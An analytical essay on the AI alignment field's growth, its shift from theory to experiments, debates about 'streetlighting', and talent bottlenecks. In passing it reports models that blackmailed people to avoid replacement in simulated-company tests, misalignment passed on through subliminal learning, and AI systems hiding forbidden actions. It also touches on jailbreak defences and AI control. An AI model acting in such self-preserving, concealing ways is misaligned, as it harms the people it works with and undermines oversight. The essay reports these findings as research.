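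It is hard to say how many fellows stay in the field. An informal study of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, some of them in policy or journalism, found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. The figure comes from a quick classification of LinkedIn profiles and is probably too high, because people who have left are less likely to list the fellowship. About a fifth of the alumni had done more than one fellowship, so adding up the programmes' totals would count some people more than once.

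### How many people work on what

The most detailed estimate of the field's size is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It puts technical AI safety, a slightly wider category than alignment, at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. The field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly after that. A curve fitted to the whole period since 2010 rises 21% a year.

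These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Several commenters thought his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. Another noticed that his new estimates for past years were all higher than his old ones, and suggested that the true 2025 total might be 50–100% higher than his estimate.

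The growth rate is even less certain, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. He lists Google DeepMind, for example, at 30 FTEs in every year since 2010. In his 2025 table, the organisations that existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs rather than 300, which would mean the field grew by 56% in three years instead of doubling. But this method leaves out growth within organisations, which was probably large at companies such as Anthropic.

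The table is more useful for seeing what people work on. Of the 604 FTEs at active organisations, 122 are at organisations that McAleese classed under interpretability, 100 at those that evaluate models and 82 at those that work on the safety of language models. Another 190 are in a miscellaneous group that does mostly empirical work. Organisations that specialise in agent foundations have 8, or about 1%. The number of people doing conceptual work is certainly higher, because McAleese gave each organisation only one category. All 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability, and a theorist at Google DeepMind would count as miscellaneous.

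Agent foundations shrank in absolute numbers as well as in share. The same table implies 17 FTEs in 2022, about 4% of the total. MIRI accounts for the whole fall, because McAleese stopped counting its 10 FTEs in 2024 and the only other change was a new one-person group. MIRI (2024) had by then put policy and communications ahead of research because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, not because it had lost an argument or jobs to engineers.

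### From arguments to experiments

Logical induction, which MIRI published in 2016, is a good example of the older conceptual work. It concerns a gap in probability theory, which offers little help to a reasoner who is still calculating. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi might reasonably say that it has a one in ten chance of being 7. But mathematics already fixes the digit, and standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, as if the reasoner had already worked everything out.

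MIRI's researchers described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, much as a market sets prices, and revises them as it proves more statements. They proved that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The procedure is far too slow to use, and MIRI did not expect machine learning researchers to use it. Soares valued it because, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory for assigning such probabilities. Any competent mathematician can check the proof, but checking it does not show whether the result matters for alignment. Soares wrote that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" for being excited about it.

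Anthropic fellows' study of subliminal learning is typical of the newer empirical work. A "teacher" language model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even when the researchers filtered the data rigorously.

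The effect occurred only if teacher and student had started out as the same model. This suggests that the numbers carry patterns specific to one network, rather than hidden content that any model could learn from. Other groups can repeat the experiment, and companies that train one model on another's output now know that filtering the output may not be enough. The result does not explain what an aligned student would be like.

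Some experiments test ideas that began as arguments. Theorists had long held that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not reach the goal once it was shut down. Other fellows put 16 leading models in a simulated company, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement, or a conflict between their goals and the company's, models from several developers did harmful things, including blackmail. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke such behaviour, so the results are little evidence of how often it would happen in normal use. But the experiment made a claim about hypothetical agents testable on real systems.

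### Which problems grew

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts events, such as publications and the founding of organisations, into families. The foundations and strategy family, which includes agent foundations and philosophical work on global risks, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60%, most of it empirical.

The percentages make the decline in foundational work look steeper than it was. Foundational work accounted for six of the nine events in the earlier period (67%) and about five of at least 82 in the later one (6%). The later period was little more than a quarter as long, so foundational work may have become a much smaller part of the field without becoming rarer. The recent years are also far better documented than the early ones, so neither the totals nor the rates reliably measure how much work people did.

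Paper counts show the growth of empirical topics more clearly. By the dataset's estimate, researchers posted about 34 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2020 and 657 in 2025. Papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but most of this growth probably came from outside alignment research, because companies had adopted RLHF to make their products more useful.

Researchers also began working on new problems, such as AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and testing models for dangerous abilities before companies release them. Both require capable models and hardly featured in the field before 2020. Empirical work therefore covers a wider range of topics than it used to, while conceptual work makes up a smaller share of the field. Whether this change was good depends on which problems matter most.

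### What counts as a result

Most of the work that MIRI's researchers singled out in 2020 was online essays, which colleagues judged mainly by discussing them. In 2018, Soares had complained that no AI venue would publish a paper reporting that its authors had been confused about something and were now a little less so. He thought it was especially hard to convince people that such results were valuable because they tend to sound obvious once stated.

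Anthropic's fellows aim to produce something public, such as a paper, within four months. Some also release software. One group published a tool that traces some of the steps a model takes to reach an output, which other researchers can use to test their own hypotheses. Work can also earn recognition because a company uses it. One fellow found a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples, and it became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's models.

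Standards have also changed within interpretability, where researchers had no shared way to evaluate work in 2020. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress by empirical feedback.

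Evaluations spread the new standards beyond the research field. Outside groups tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and in 2023 the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes. A company or government can act on a finding that a model can carry out a cyberattack, but it can do little with a theorem about idealised agents. Even so, alignment has no equivalent of DARPA's speech contests, where both sides agreed on what the right answer was, and an unsafe model may pass an evaluation that misses the problem.

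### Were the engineers the cause?

Much of this might have happened without an influx of engineers, because researchers now had capable models to experiment on. Jones's own argument that GPT-3 created the demand for engineers supports this view. McAleese's estimates also start to rise quickly in about 2020.

MIRI's experience is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It brought in engineers before GPT-3 existed, gave them no large models to study, and did not become an empirical organisation. But MIRI avoided neural networks on purpose, so it might have continued to avoid them even if GPT-3 had been available. It also kept its results private, so its engineers had little chance to change how others worked.

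GPT-3 cannot be the whole explanation either. *Circuits*, an influential series of interpretability articles on networks that recognise images, began in March 2020, two months before GPT-3 came out. The work on human preferences was three years older. A few researchers were already using smaller models, which were good enough for some experiments.

Funding may have mattered as much as language models. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder, gave Redwood $9.4 million in 2021, the year it was founded, and $10.7 million in 2022. Each grant was larger than MIRI's entire 2020 spending of just over $7.4 million. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggests that abstract theory stopped convincing donors once work on language models seemed to decide everything. Donors may themselves have been responding to the models, so the effects of funding and models are hard to separate.

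People already in the field also led part of the shift. As in computational linguistics, some of those who knew the old approach best chose to leave it. Shlegeris went from recruiting for MIRI to running bootcamps at Redwood. Evan Hubinger, while still at MIRI, spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for making AI safe that relied on methods like those already in use.

Engineers probably did more to expand the change than to start it. A few researchers could have run small experiments on GPT-3, but not projects with a million lines of code. Engineers also make the change harder to reverse, because fellowships select people who can run experiments, mentors offer them problems that suit those skills, and some of the fellows will become mentors. Measuring the engineers' separate effect would require comparing organisations that had the same access to models but hired different numbers of engineers.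 McAleese's table can't be used for this because it lists where people work but not what they did before.

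## Does growth push alignment research toward the easiest problems?

Empirical alignment research may have grown because it deals with the most important problems, or because newcomers can get results from it quickly. John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, thinks it was mostly the second. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he writes that he had hoped the field would acquire a paradigm and then make much faster progress. He now considers that hope "basically dead" because he thinks most researchers are streetlighting, or choosing problems that are easy over those that are important. He tries to explain how a field could end up this way rather than prove that it has, and refers doubters to other essays, including one by Soares.

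### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who join a programme such as MATS or get a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. After a few months Alice understands why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical work on AI governance. If she had stayed, she might have burned out or lost her funding. Bob has small but visible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

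Neither of them acted foolishly, and neither did the funders. But if the same thing happens to hundreds of newcomers, most of those who remain will be working on easy problems. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could still be the right ones. His model therefore supports only the conclusion that a problem's popularity is poor evidence of its importance, which is a narrower claim than his verdict on the field.

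He doubts that selection is the whole explanation, because newcomers also drift toward easy problems on their own. His third character, Carol, is studying ELK when she notices how much trouble tampered sensors would cause. Suppose an AI system guards a building and people judge its work from camera footage. The system could keep thieves out or feed the cameras a false picture, and the footage would look the same. People could not correct the tampering because they would not see it, and training on the footage would reward both behaviours equally.

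Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by saying that the easier version will help a little, or that it will make the next generation of AI safe enough to solve the rest. But Wentworth thinks she usually does not consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

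The claim about flinching is much harder to test than the claim about selection. Wentworth is guessing what other people are thinking, which he admits is unfair to them, and he says that anyone argued out of one excuse will promptly find another. On that view, a researcher with a good reason for simplifying a problem looks the same as one with a bad reason. Good scientists often simplify problems, as Delbrück did by choosing to study phages.

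Wentworth also thinks AI companies select the ideas that suit them. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but also needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers and adopts Paul's view of the risks over Eliezer's, because Eliezer's rules out racing and Paul's can be interpreted loosely enough to permit it. The version that spreads through the company supports racing more than anything Paul believes. All three names belong to real people in the field, but the story is hypothetical and Wentworth offers no documents to support it.

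Another researcher, replying to Wentworth, suggested a mechanism that involves engineers more directly. AI companies do engineering-heavy safety work, so they look for excellent engineers. These engineers can make immediate progress on a problem someone hands them, but may spend little time asking which directions are worth pursuing.

### Doable problems in cancer research

The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied real scientists in a position similar to Alice and Bob's. For *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), she interviewed and observed American cancer researchers until 1986. In 1987, she had written about how scientists construct "doable" problems. A problem is doable if scientists can investigate it with available techniques, their laboratory has the necessary staff and equipment or can get them cheaply, and the results will satisfy an audience such as a funder.

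In the early 1980s, many cancer researchers found such problems in what Fujimura calls a package, which combined the oncogene theory with a set of techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA. The theory holds that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes. The techniques took rare skill at first, but by 1984 manuals provided recipes for them, and a laboratory could order DNA samples for little more than the cost of shipping. The chemist Walter Gilbert described a student with no experience of reading DNA sequences who worked out about 1,000 units of a DNA molecule in seven months, then finished the rest in another six and had a thesis.

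The National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects totalling $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 totalling $103.2 million in 1987. Part of the increase may be relabelling, since the agency only created the category in 1983 and applicants had good reason to use a fashionable word.

A graduate student told Fujimura that he had switched from immunology after his professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." Another researcher described his project as identifying a protein, cloning its gene and sequencing it. He said the work might not solve the cancer problem but would give some information. A senior investigator said that a new assistant professor needs data quickly, on very little money, to win a first grant, and so "doesn't go to the fundamental problems that are very difficult". Fujimura thinks that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had.

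Researchers can end up working on easier problems without being afraid of hard ones. A specialist in tumour viruses told Fujimura that funders would turn away anyone who said not to expect progress within five years. If alignment researchers avoid hard problems for the same reason, longer grants might help more than recruiting bolder people.

Other lines of cancer research lost money as well as attention. The National Cancer Institute expected no real increase in its budget, and its director said that something had to be cut. Spending on chemotherapy research had already fallen by about 30% in six years, though he gave scientific reasons for the decline. A growing topic is more likely to shrink others in absolute terms when the total budget is fixed, as the number of jobs was for American mathematicians who competed with Soviet émigrés.

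But some of the doable problems in cancer research turned out to be important. The drug trastuzumab, which American regulators approved in 1998, treats breast cancers driven by the oncogene HER2. Fujimura's study ended too early to cover such results. Cancer researchers could eventually treat patients to find out whether their problems mattered, whereas alignment researchers cannot test their methods on AI systems that don't exist yet.

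### How fast would foundational work disappear?

Selection can reduce the share of a field's effort that goes to foundational work even while the amount of that work grows. Imagine a field in which 40 people work on foundational problems and 60 on tractable ones, and all of them stay where they are. Then 300 newcomers arrive. Sixty try foundational work, where 60% continue each year, so about 13 are left after three years. The other 240 take up tractable work, where 90% continue each year, so about 175 are left. The number of people doing foundational work has grown from 40 to 53, but their share of the field has fallen from 40% to about 18%.

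| | Foundational | Tractable | Foundational share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the influx | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| When the newcomers arrive | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Three years later | 53 | 235 | 18% |
| Three years later, if 80% of foundational newcomers carry on each year | 71 | 235 | 23% |

The foundational share falls by more than half, even though 13 more people are doing foundational work than before. Most of the fall happens as soon as the newcomers arrive, because only a fifth of them choose foundational problems. The rest happens because foundational newcomers, facing Alice's difficulty, are less likely to continue than the others. If they continued at the same rate, 44 of them would remain instead of 13, and the foundational share would be 26%.

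The number of people doing foundational work falls below 40 only if more than 13 of the incumbents, about a third, switch or leave. A small field can lose that many through one decision. For example, MIRI's turn from research to policy halved McAleese's count of people at agent foundations organisations.

The last row of the table assumes instead that 80% of the foundational newcomers carry on each year, which leaves 31 of the original 60 after three years. Doubling the number who start, while still losing 40% a year, would leave only 26. A funder who wanted more foundational researchers might therefore do better to support people for longer than to persuade more of them to try. But in a head count, Alice in her third fruitless year counts the same as someone who is making progress.

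All these rates are invented. Nobody seems to have measured how long newcomers to alignment stay with each kind of problem.

### The problem Soares thinks nobody is attacking

The example assumes that people can tell which problems are foundational. In 2022 Soares described one that he thought almost everyone was missing, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to extend rapidly to new areas, but that the good behavior it learned in training will not. He compares this to human evolution, which shaped people to have offspring, but people became intelligent enough to invent birth control.

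Soares considered whether each of more than a dozen proposals would help with this problem. One was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. He objected that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system pursuing even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. Another proposal was to train one system to report what another knows. Soares thought the reporting system would lose track once the other began inventing its own concepts. A third was to divide AI into many narrow services, none of them dangerous alone. He regarded this as a way around the problem rather than a solution.

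He thought most newcomers ended up doing research with little bearing on the hard parts of alignment, a prospect he called "death by problem not assailed". In his view, some had plans that missed the problem, others studied some feature of current models and called it alignment, and a few worked on making AI more capable in order to "stay near the action".

Soares wrote most of the opposing arguments himself, as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and showed only a few to the researchers themselves. His verdicts also depend on the sharp left turn. If training produces both abilities and good behaviour gradually, several of the plans he rejects might work. One of his imaginary opponents says he is overconfident about this.

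Soares cares more about the number of serious attempts than about their share of the field. He would begin to feel hopeful if 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches, even if he doubted each one. He expected the few theorists MIRI supported to need about a century at the recent rate of progress, but thought that one of fifty such people might find the right line of research. By this reasoning, the influx in the example is good news because it adds 13 people to foundational work. Wentworth has more reason to worry about the share, since he thinks the most popular work attracts the next newcomers.

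### Is it wrong to choose problems you can solve?

A later, hostile review that appears with Wentworth's essay argues that much of what he calls streetlighting is a correct decision to work on tractable problems. Suppose that solving one problem would be worth ten times as much as solving another, but a year's work has a 1% chance of solving the first and a 30% chance of solving the second. Spending the year on the second problem then has three times the expected value.

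Wentworth could answer that the second problem is worth almost nothing, because solving it would not help to align an AI system much more capable than people. The two sides would then disagree about how important each problem is, which the story of Alice and Bob cannot settle. The best choice of problem also changes as more people join a field. Another researcher who replied to Wentworth considered empirical work valuable, but thought that one more person would now achieve more by working on theory, because so few people do.

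Gao replied that most work in any field is poor, and a few people do good work anyway. He compared alignment with work on making AI more capable. For years, some language and vision specialists dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of understanding, but progress came from neural networks. Gao thinks at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference are useless for building AGI, yet the field has moved alarmingly fast.

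Wentworth agreed that a field can progress despite a lot of poor work, but complained that in alignment the poor work attracts the most attention. Gao answered that this had been true of AI as well, since many academics disliked GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on the benefits of larger models.

Gao's comparison is a serious problem for anyone who thinks they can spot a dead end by looking at it, but it offers less reassurance that good alignment ideas will succeed. Developers could see that larger language models wrote better, so good ideas could succeed eventually even if reviewers disliked them. An alignment method, however, might pass every available test and still fail on a more capable system.

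Wentworth and Soares came closest to agreeing on interpretability. Wentworth thought the subfield might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as there seems to be. Soares also made an exception for it, although he thought its researchers were aiming too low. He wanted tools that would still work on difficult concepts in a very capable system, and would let people understand its mind well enough to redirect it. About a fifth of the people in McAleese's table work at organisations he classed under interpretability, so these exceptions narrow the claim that the field ignores its core problems.

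In 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering and moved toward the more modest goals that worried Soares. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether they flinched from a hard problem, as Carol did, or studied it properly and correctly saw that they were getting nowhere, as Alice did.

Gao listed four other kinds of empirical work that he thought might help. One was building small models that show a suspected fault, such as deception, to study it. The others were finding out why neural networks behave well in some new situations and badly in others, designing measures of good behaviour that a system cannot exploit, and helping people supervise systems that know more than they do. Wentworth called all four "basically useless" for aligning AI much smarter than people, but then made an exception for one mathematical approach to studying how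 networks behave in new situations. He granted that some of the work might be useful as propaganda, because it shows alarming behaviour to the public. He gave few details about what was wrong with the research itself, and another participant complained that critics like him often seem not to have read the papers they dismiss.

The favourable reviewer of Wentworth's essay found the account of streetlighting insightful but questioned its goal. The reviewer argued that people with good taste in problems can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly. Mills's decision to study "radio stars" worked out this way.

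### The opposite complaint, that theory is the weak part

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, also thought that hardly anyone was working on the core of the problem. But in 2023 he argued that alignment needed more experiments, and that much of its theory had too little to do with real AI models.

He described the core problem as supervision. Current methods, including RLHF, rely on people to judge what a model does. Suppose a future model that is better than people at many tasks proposes a long plan for running a business, along with a lot of computer code, and its owner wants to know whether the plan would break the law. If no human can understand the plan, nobody can reliably reward the model for proposing a lawful one, and asking the model helps only if it answers honestly.

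Aschenbrenner expected the solution to alignment to come from machine learning, because he thought almost all progress in deep learning had been empirical, often based on intuition and crude tricks. He was very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory, like MIRI's, would solve the problem. He was also more critical of interpretability than Soares or Wentworth, and compared it to trying to secure a nuclear reactor by doing basic research with particle colliders when someone is about to switch the reactor on.

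He also criticized some empirical work. He thought RLHF would predictably stop working on superhuman models, and he found it embarrassing that the best available plan was to improve it step by step and then use AI to help with the rest. He liked research that combined theory and experiment, and praised a method for detecting whether a model is being honest without people having to label answers as true or false. Its designers had first asked what might still work on a system that people could not supervise, then tested their idea on existing models.

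Aschenbrenner estimated that perhaps 100,000 people were working on machine learning, and he wanted the best of them to join alignment research. Like Wentworth, he thought the field had recruited too few people who could make progress on hard problems, but he looked for them in a discipline that Wentworth thinks no longer gives the right training.

The history of deep learning supports Aschenbrenner if alignment resembles the problem of making AI more capable. Soares would say it does not, because success on current models reveals little about behaviour after a sharp left turn. Aschenbrenner's favourite kind of research partly answers this objection, since researchers begin by asking what will change as models improve. But they still have to guess the answer, and such guessing is conceptual work.

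### Physicists, philosophers and a separate community

Wentworth blames recruitment for much of the trouble. He believes most newcomers have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. He thinks these clubs attract fairly ordinary science and engineering students who lack the skill to see a way into the core problems. He would look for people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without a doctorate. He has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried to train people, and he thinks nothing can replace years of technical study.

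A reply written from MATS's perspective disputed the facts. Only about 20% of scholars in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. Its applicants came mostly through personal recommendations, followed by posts on X, introductory courses and two websites, and student groups came sixth. This shows that Wentworth misdescribed the people in one of the field's main programmes. It is weaker evidence against his claim about where people first hear of alignment, because someone could join a club as a student and apply to MATS years later on a friend's recommendation. The selection argument doesn't depend on these facts, since a physicist on a six-month grant would face the same pressure as Alice.

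His evidence that physicists do better is thin. He says they tend to see ways to begin as soon as they understand the hard parts, and mentions the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. But people who attend have already decided that alignment theory is worth working on. Seeing a way to begin is also different from making progress. Delbrück hoped to find new laws of physics by studying genes, and he didn't find any.

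Others doubted that Wentworth had identified the right skill. One commenter had met extremely clever people who were probably very good at hard problems but had not thought much about which solutions would help. Another, aysja, argued in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment* that a field without a paradigm needs people who can judge for themselves what makes sense, invent new concepts and notice when they are confused. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to MATS under an earlier name, similarly says that independent alignment researchers should be unusually good at the philosophy of science, partly because the field has no paradigm. The crowded physics courses of the 1950s suggest that rapid growth is unlikely to supply this skill.

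Wentworth would also like the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues would reward progress on the core problems. Separation can protect unpopular work, and it might free theorists from having to produce something visible every few months. But MIRI tried something close to this with its mostly private research from 2017 to 2020, which by its own account largely failed. The social network researchers and the physicists who ignored each other after 1998 also repeated work and missed corrections. ILIAD's supporters are themselves divided. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise it, considers theory neglected and perhaps crucial, but he finds blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly and fears that they make theory harder to promote.

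A field could keep plenty of foundational work and still narrow by recruiting everyone from a few technical disciplines. In September 2023, a British government taskforce on advanced AI announced that it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, warned that hiring this way would repeat old mistakes. Engineers had designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in cars at much higher rates as a result. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, were less accurate on darker skin and missed dangerously low levels during the COVID-19 pandemic.

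These examples show that technical experts can overlook whole groups of people, but not that hiring engineers pushes other disciplines out. Vallor and Luger give no figures for posts or grants that other disciplines lost, and they run a programme that funds the kind of mixed research they recommend. Their strongest point is that technical experts have no special training in deciding whose values should count when the goal is to keep AI in line with "our values and intentions". Wentworth's physicists would be no better prepared to decide this than the engineers.

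### What evidence would decide between these views

Tracking what newcomers work on would test the story of Alice and Bob. Programmes such as MATS could record each person's research problem at the start, ask again every year, and find out whether those who switched had run out of money, ideas or interest. The informal study of 647 fellowship alumni measured only whether they still worked in AI safety. If people who began on foundational problems were no more likely to switch or leave than other newcomers, selection could not explain much of the narrowing.

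It would take an experiment to tell selection from flinching. A funder could choose promising applicants with foundational projects and randomly assign them three years or six months of support. If deadlines drive people toward easy problems, those with three years should stay with hard problems much more often. If people flinch within seconds of meeting a hard problem, the length of the grant should make little difference. Including both physicists and machine learning engineers would also test Wentworth's advice on recruitment, if the judges did not know the applicants' backgrounds.

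To check Vallor and Luger's concern, it would help to have yearly records of the disciplines of the people hired and funded, in numbers as well as percentages. If the number of philosophers or social scientists fell while the total budget grew, that would be a reason to suspect that engineers had displaced them.

It is much harder to measure whether the tractable problems matter. Interpretability is probably the best place to start, because Wentworth, Soares and Gao all think it could help. They could agree in advance on a result that would count as progress on the core problem, such as a tool that correctly identifies an unfamiliar concept in a model more capable than any it was developed on. All three would then have reason to treat a later success or failure as evidence.

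Perhaps no such test would be enough for Soares. He does not expect people to have much more evidence before the sharp left turn than they have now, so good results on the models available at the time would do little to reassure him. Funders who take his view seriously would have to support some foundational work without waiting for experiments to settle the argument.

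## Would more engineers speed up alignment research?

Jones reported in 2021 that Anthropic's safety work lacked great engineers more than anything else, so hiring more of them was the obvious way to speed it up. Whether it still is depends on what limits projects, which could be engineering, computing power, supervision or ideas.

Suppose an experiment takes 20 weeks. Researchers spend 10 of them writing and fixing code, 4 waiting for models to train, and 6 deciding what to test and what the results mean. If better engineers cut the coding from 10 weeks to 1, the project would take 11 weeks, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law. More engineers would also let a team run several experiments at once, but each would need computing power and someone to choose the question.

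### What teams wanted in 2024

In early 2024, MATS held 31 interviews with researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others in AI safety to find out what kinds of people the field was short of. Its report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), describes three types of researcher. Connectors link theory to experiment and open up new lines of research. Iterators are strong experimenters who quickly use each result to try something better. Amplifiers can do useful research but are best at managing people and projects.

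Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted iterators most and amplifiers second. Organisations with fewer than 10 people also put iterators first, followed by machine learning engineers. Those with 10 to 30 people wanted amplifiers most. Connectors came up as a need only in independent research, where they ranked behind iterators.

So engineering skill alone was no longer the main shortage by 2024. Iterators usually write good code, but they also have to judge which results are worth following up, and generalist engineers haven't been trained to do that. The low demand for connectors is harder to interpret. The field may have had enough new ideas, or teams may hire people to pursue the ideas they already have. A team committed to one line of research has little reason to advertise for someone who might replace that research with something else.

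### More trainees than supervisors

By 2025, people who ran AI safety organisations were complaining that the field trained junior researchers and neglected almost everyone else. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships, perhaps three were for people who did not want to do research. In a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism put leadership, policy expertise and media work at the top of the skills most valuable to recruit. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gave too little credit to people who start and build organisations, and that this held back its growth.

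Training fewer researchers would not necessarily help. One person with long experience hiring for technical teams said it is easier to teach a researcher to manage people than to teach a manager enough of the subject to set priorities. If that is right, most future research leads are now junior researchers.

Thousands of people apply for fellowships every year, but a commenter on *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) thought that alignment jobs at top companies sometimes go unfilled because too few candidates are strong enough. The commenter based this on an impression of people already in those jobs, some of whom seemed unreliable or had long unproductive spells.

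A field can have too many applicants and too few researchers at once. For example, a field with 50 research leads who can each properly supervise four juniors has 200 places. If 300 engineers arrive, 100 of them have no supervisor. If 5% of supervised juniors become leads each year, 10 do so in the first year, which frees their 10 places and creates 40 new ones, so 50 of the people waiting can start. The other 50 get places in the second year. But if another 100 engineers arrive every year, the queue passes 200 in the third year and starts to shrink only in the fifth.

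Suppose each lead in a field supervises four juniors, and 5% of juniors become leads each year. Ignoring people who leave, the field can grow by 4 × 5%, or 20%, a year. To avoid a queue for supervision, leads could take six juniors each, but at three hours a week per junior, their supervision time would rise from 12 hours a week to 18. If juniors then learned more slowly and only 3% became leads each year, the field could grow by only 18% a year. These numbers are invented, and some engineers, such as those who maintain software that many teams share, need little supervision.

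Fred Brooks, who managed the writing of an operating system for IBM, described a similar problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to teach the newcomers, some tasks can't be divided, and the number of pairs who may need to talk rises faster than the number of people, from 45 pairs in a team of 10 to 190 in a team of 20.

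Brooks's law applies to a team more than to a field. A hundred people working on one project form 4,950 pairs, but 20 separate teams of five have only 200 pairs within them. A field can therefore avoid much of the extra communication by adding teams instead of enlarging them, as long as it has a lead for each. The time spent teaching newcomers is harder to avoid. Their work eventually makes up for it, so how much that time matters depends on how long people think they have before much more capable AI arrives.

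### Teaching a model the reasons

Engineering can reduce harmful behavior in AI models, as work on blackmail shows. Earlier models sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated-company tests, but by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic changed its training.

Kutasov and colleagues first looked for the cause of the misbehavior. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model could not use tools such as email. They think that when a model was acting alone in a scenario about office drama, it relied on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AI. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

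Researchers first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on situations similar to those in the tests. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then produced new examples in which the AI also explained the values behind its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

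A very different set of examples did as well with 1/28 as much text. In these, a user asks the AI for advice about their own ethical dilemma, so the AI has nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. The most important step in making the examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

Training on cases like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. The model trained on giving advice did best in that audit. Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included cases like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

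In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, few of which involved blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning.

Much of this work was engineering. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of a dataset was among the most important parts, and a generalist engineer could build programs that generate and filter examples. But the largest gains came from the idea that, to behave well, a model should learn reasons as well as actions. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they can't rule out dangerous behaviour that their tests missed.

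Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had seen one kind of training generalise and another fail to. Researchers can test whether a kind of training generalises, but they have no theory that predicts the result. More engineers could test more datasets, but they would be less help in finding such a theory. Without one, nobody knows whether a method will still work on a much more capable model.

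According to the same update, Lindsey's team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Smith and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

Lindsey gives practical reasons. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so somebody has to investigate what they were "thinking". Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their output. This gives engineers plenty of work building tools that monitor a model's internal activity. It also takes effort away from the older, more fundamental project, even though nobody seems to have decided it was worthless.

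### When AI agents do the engineering

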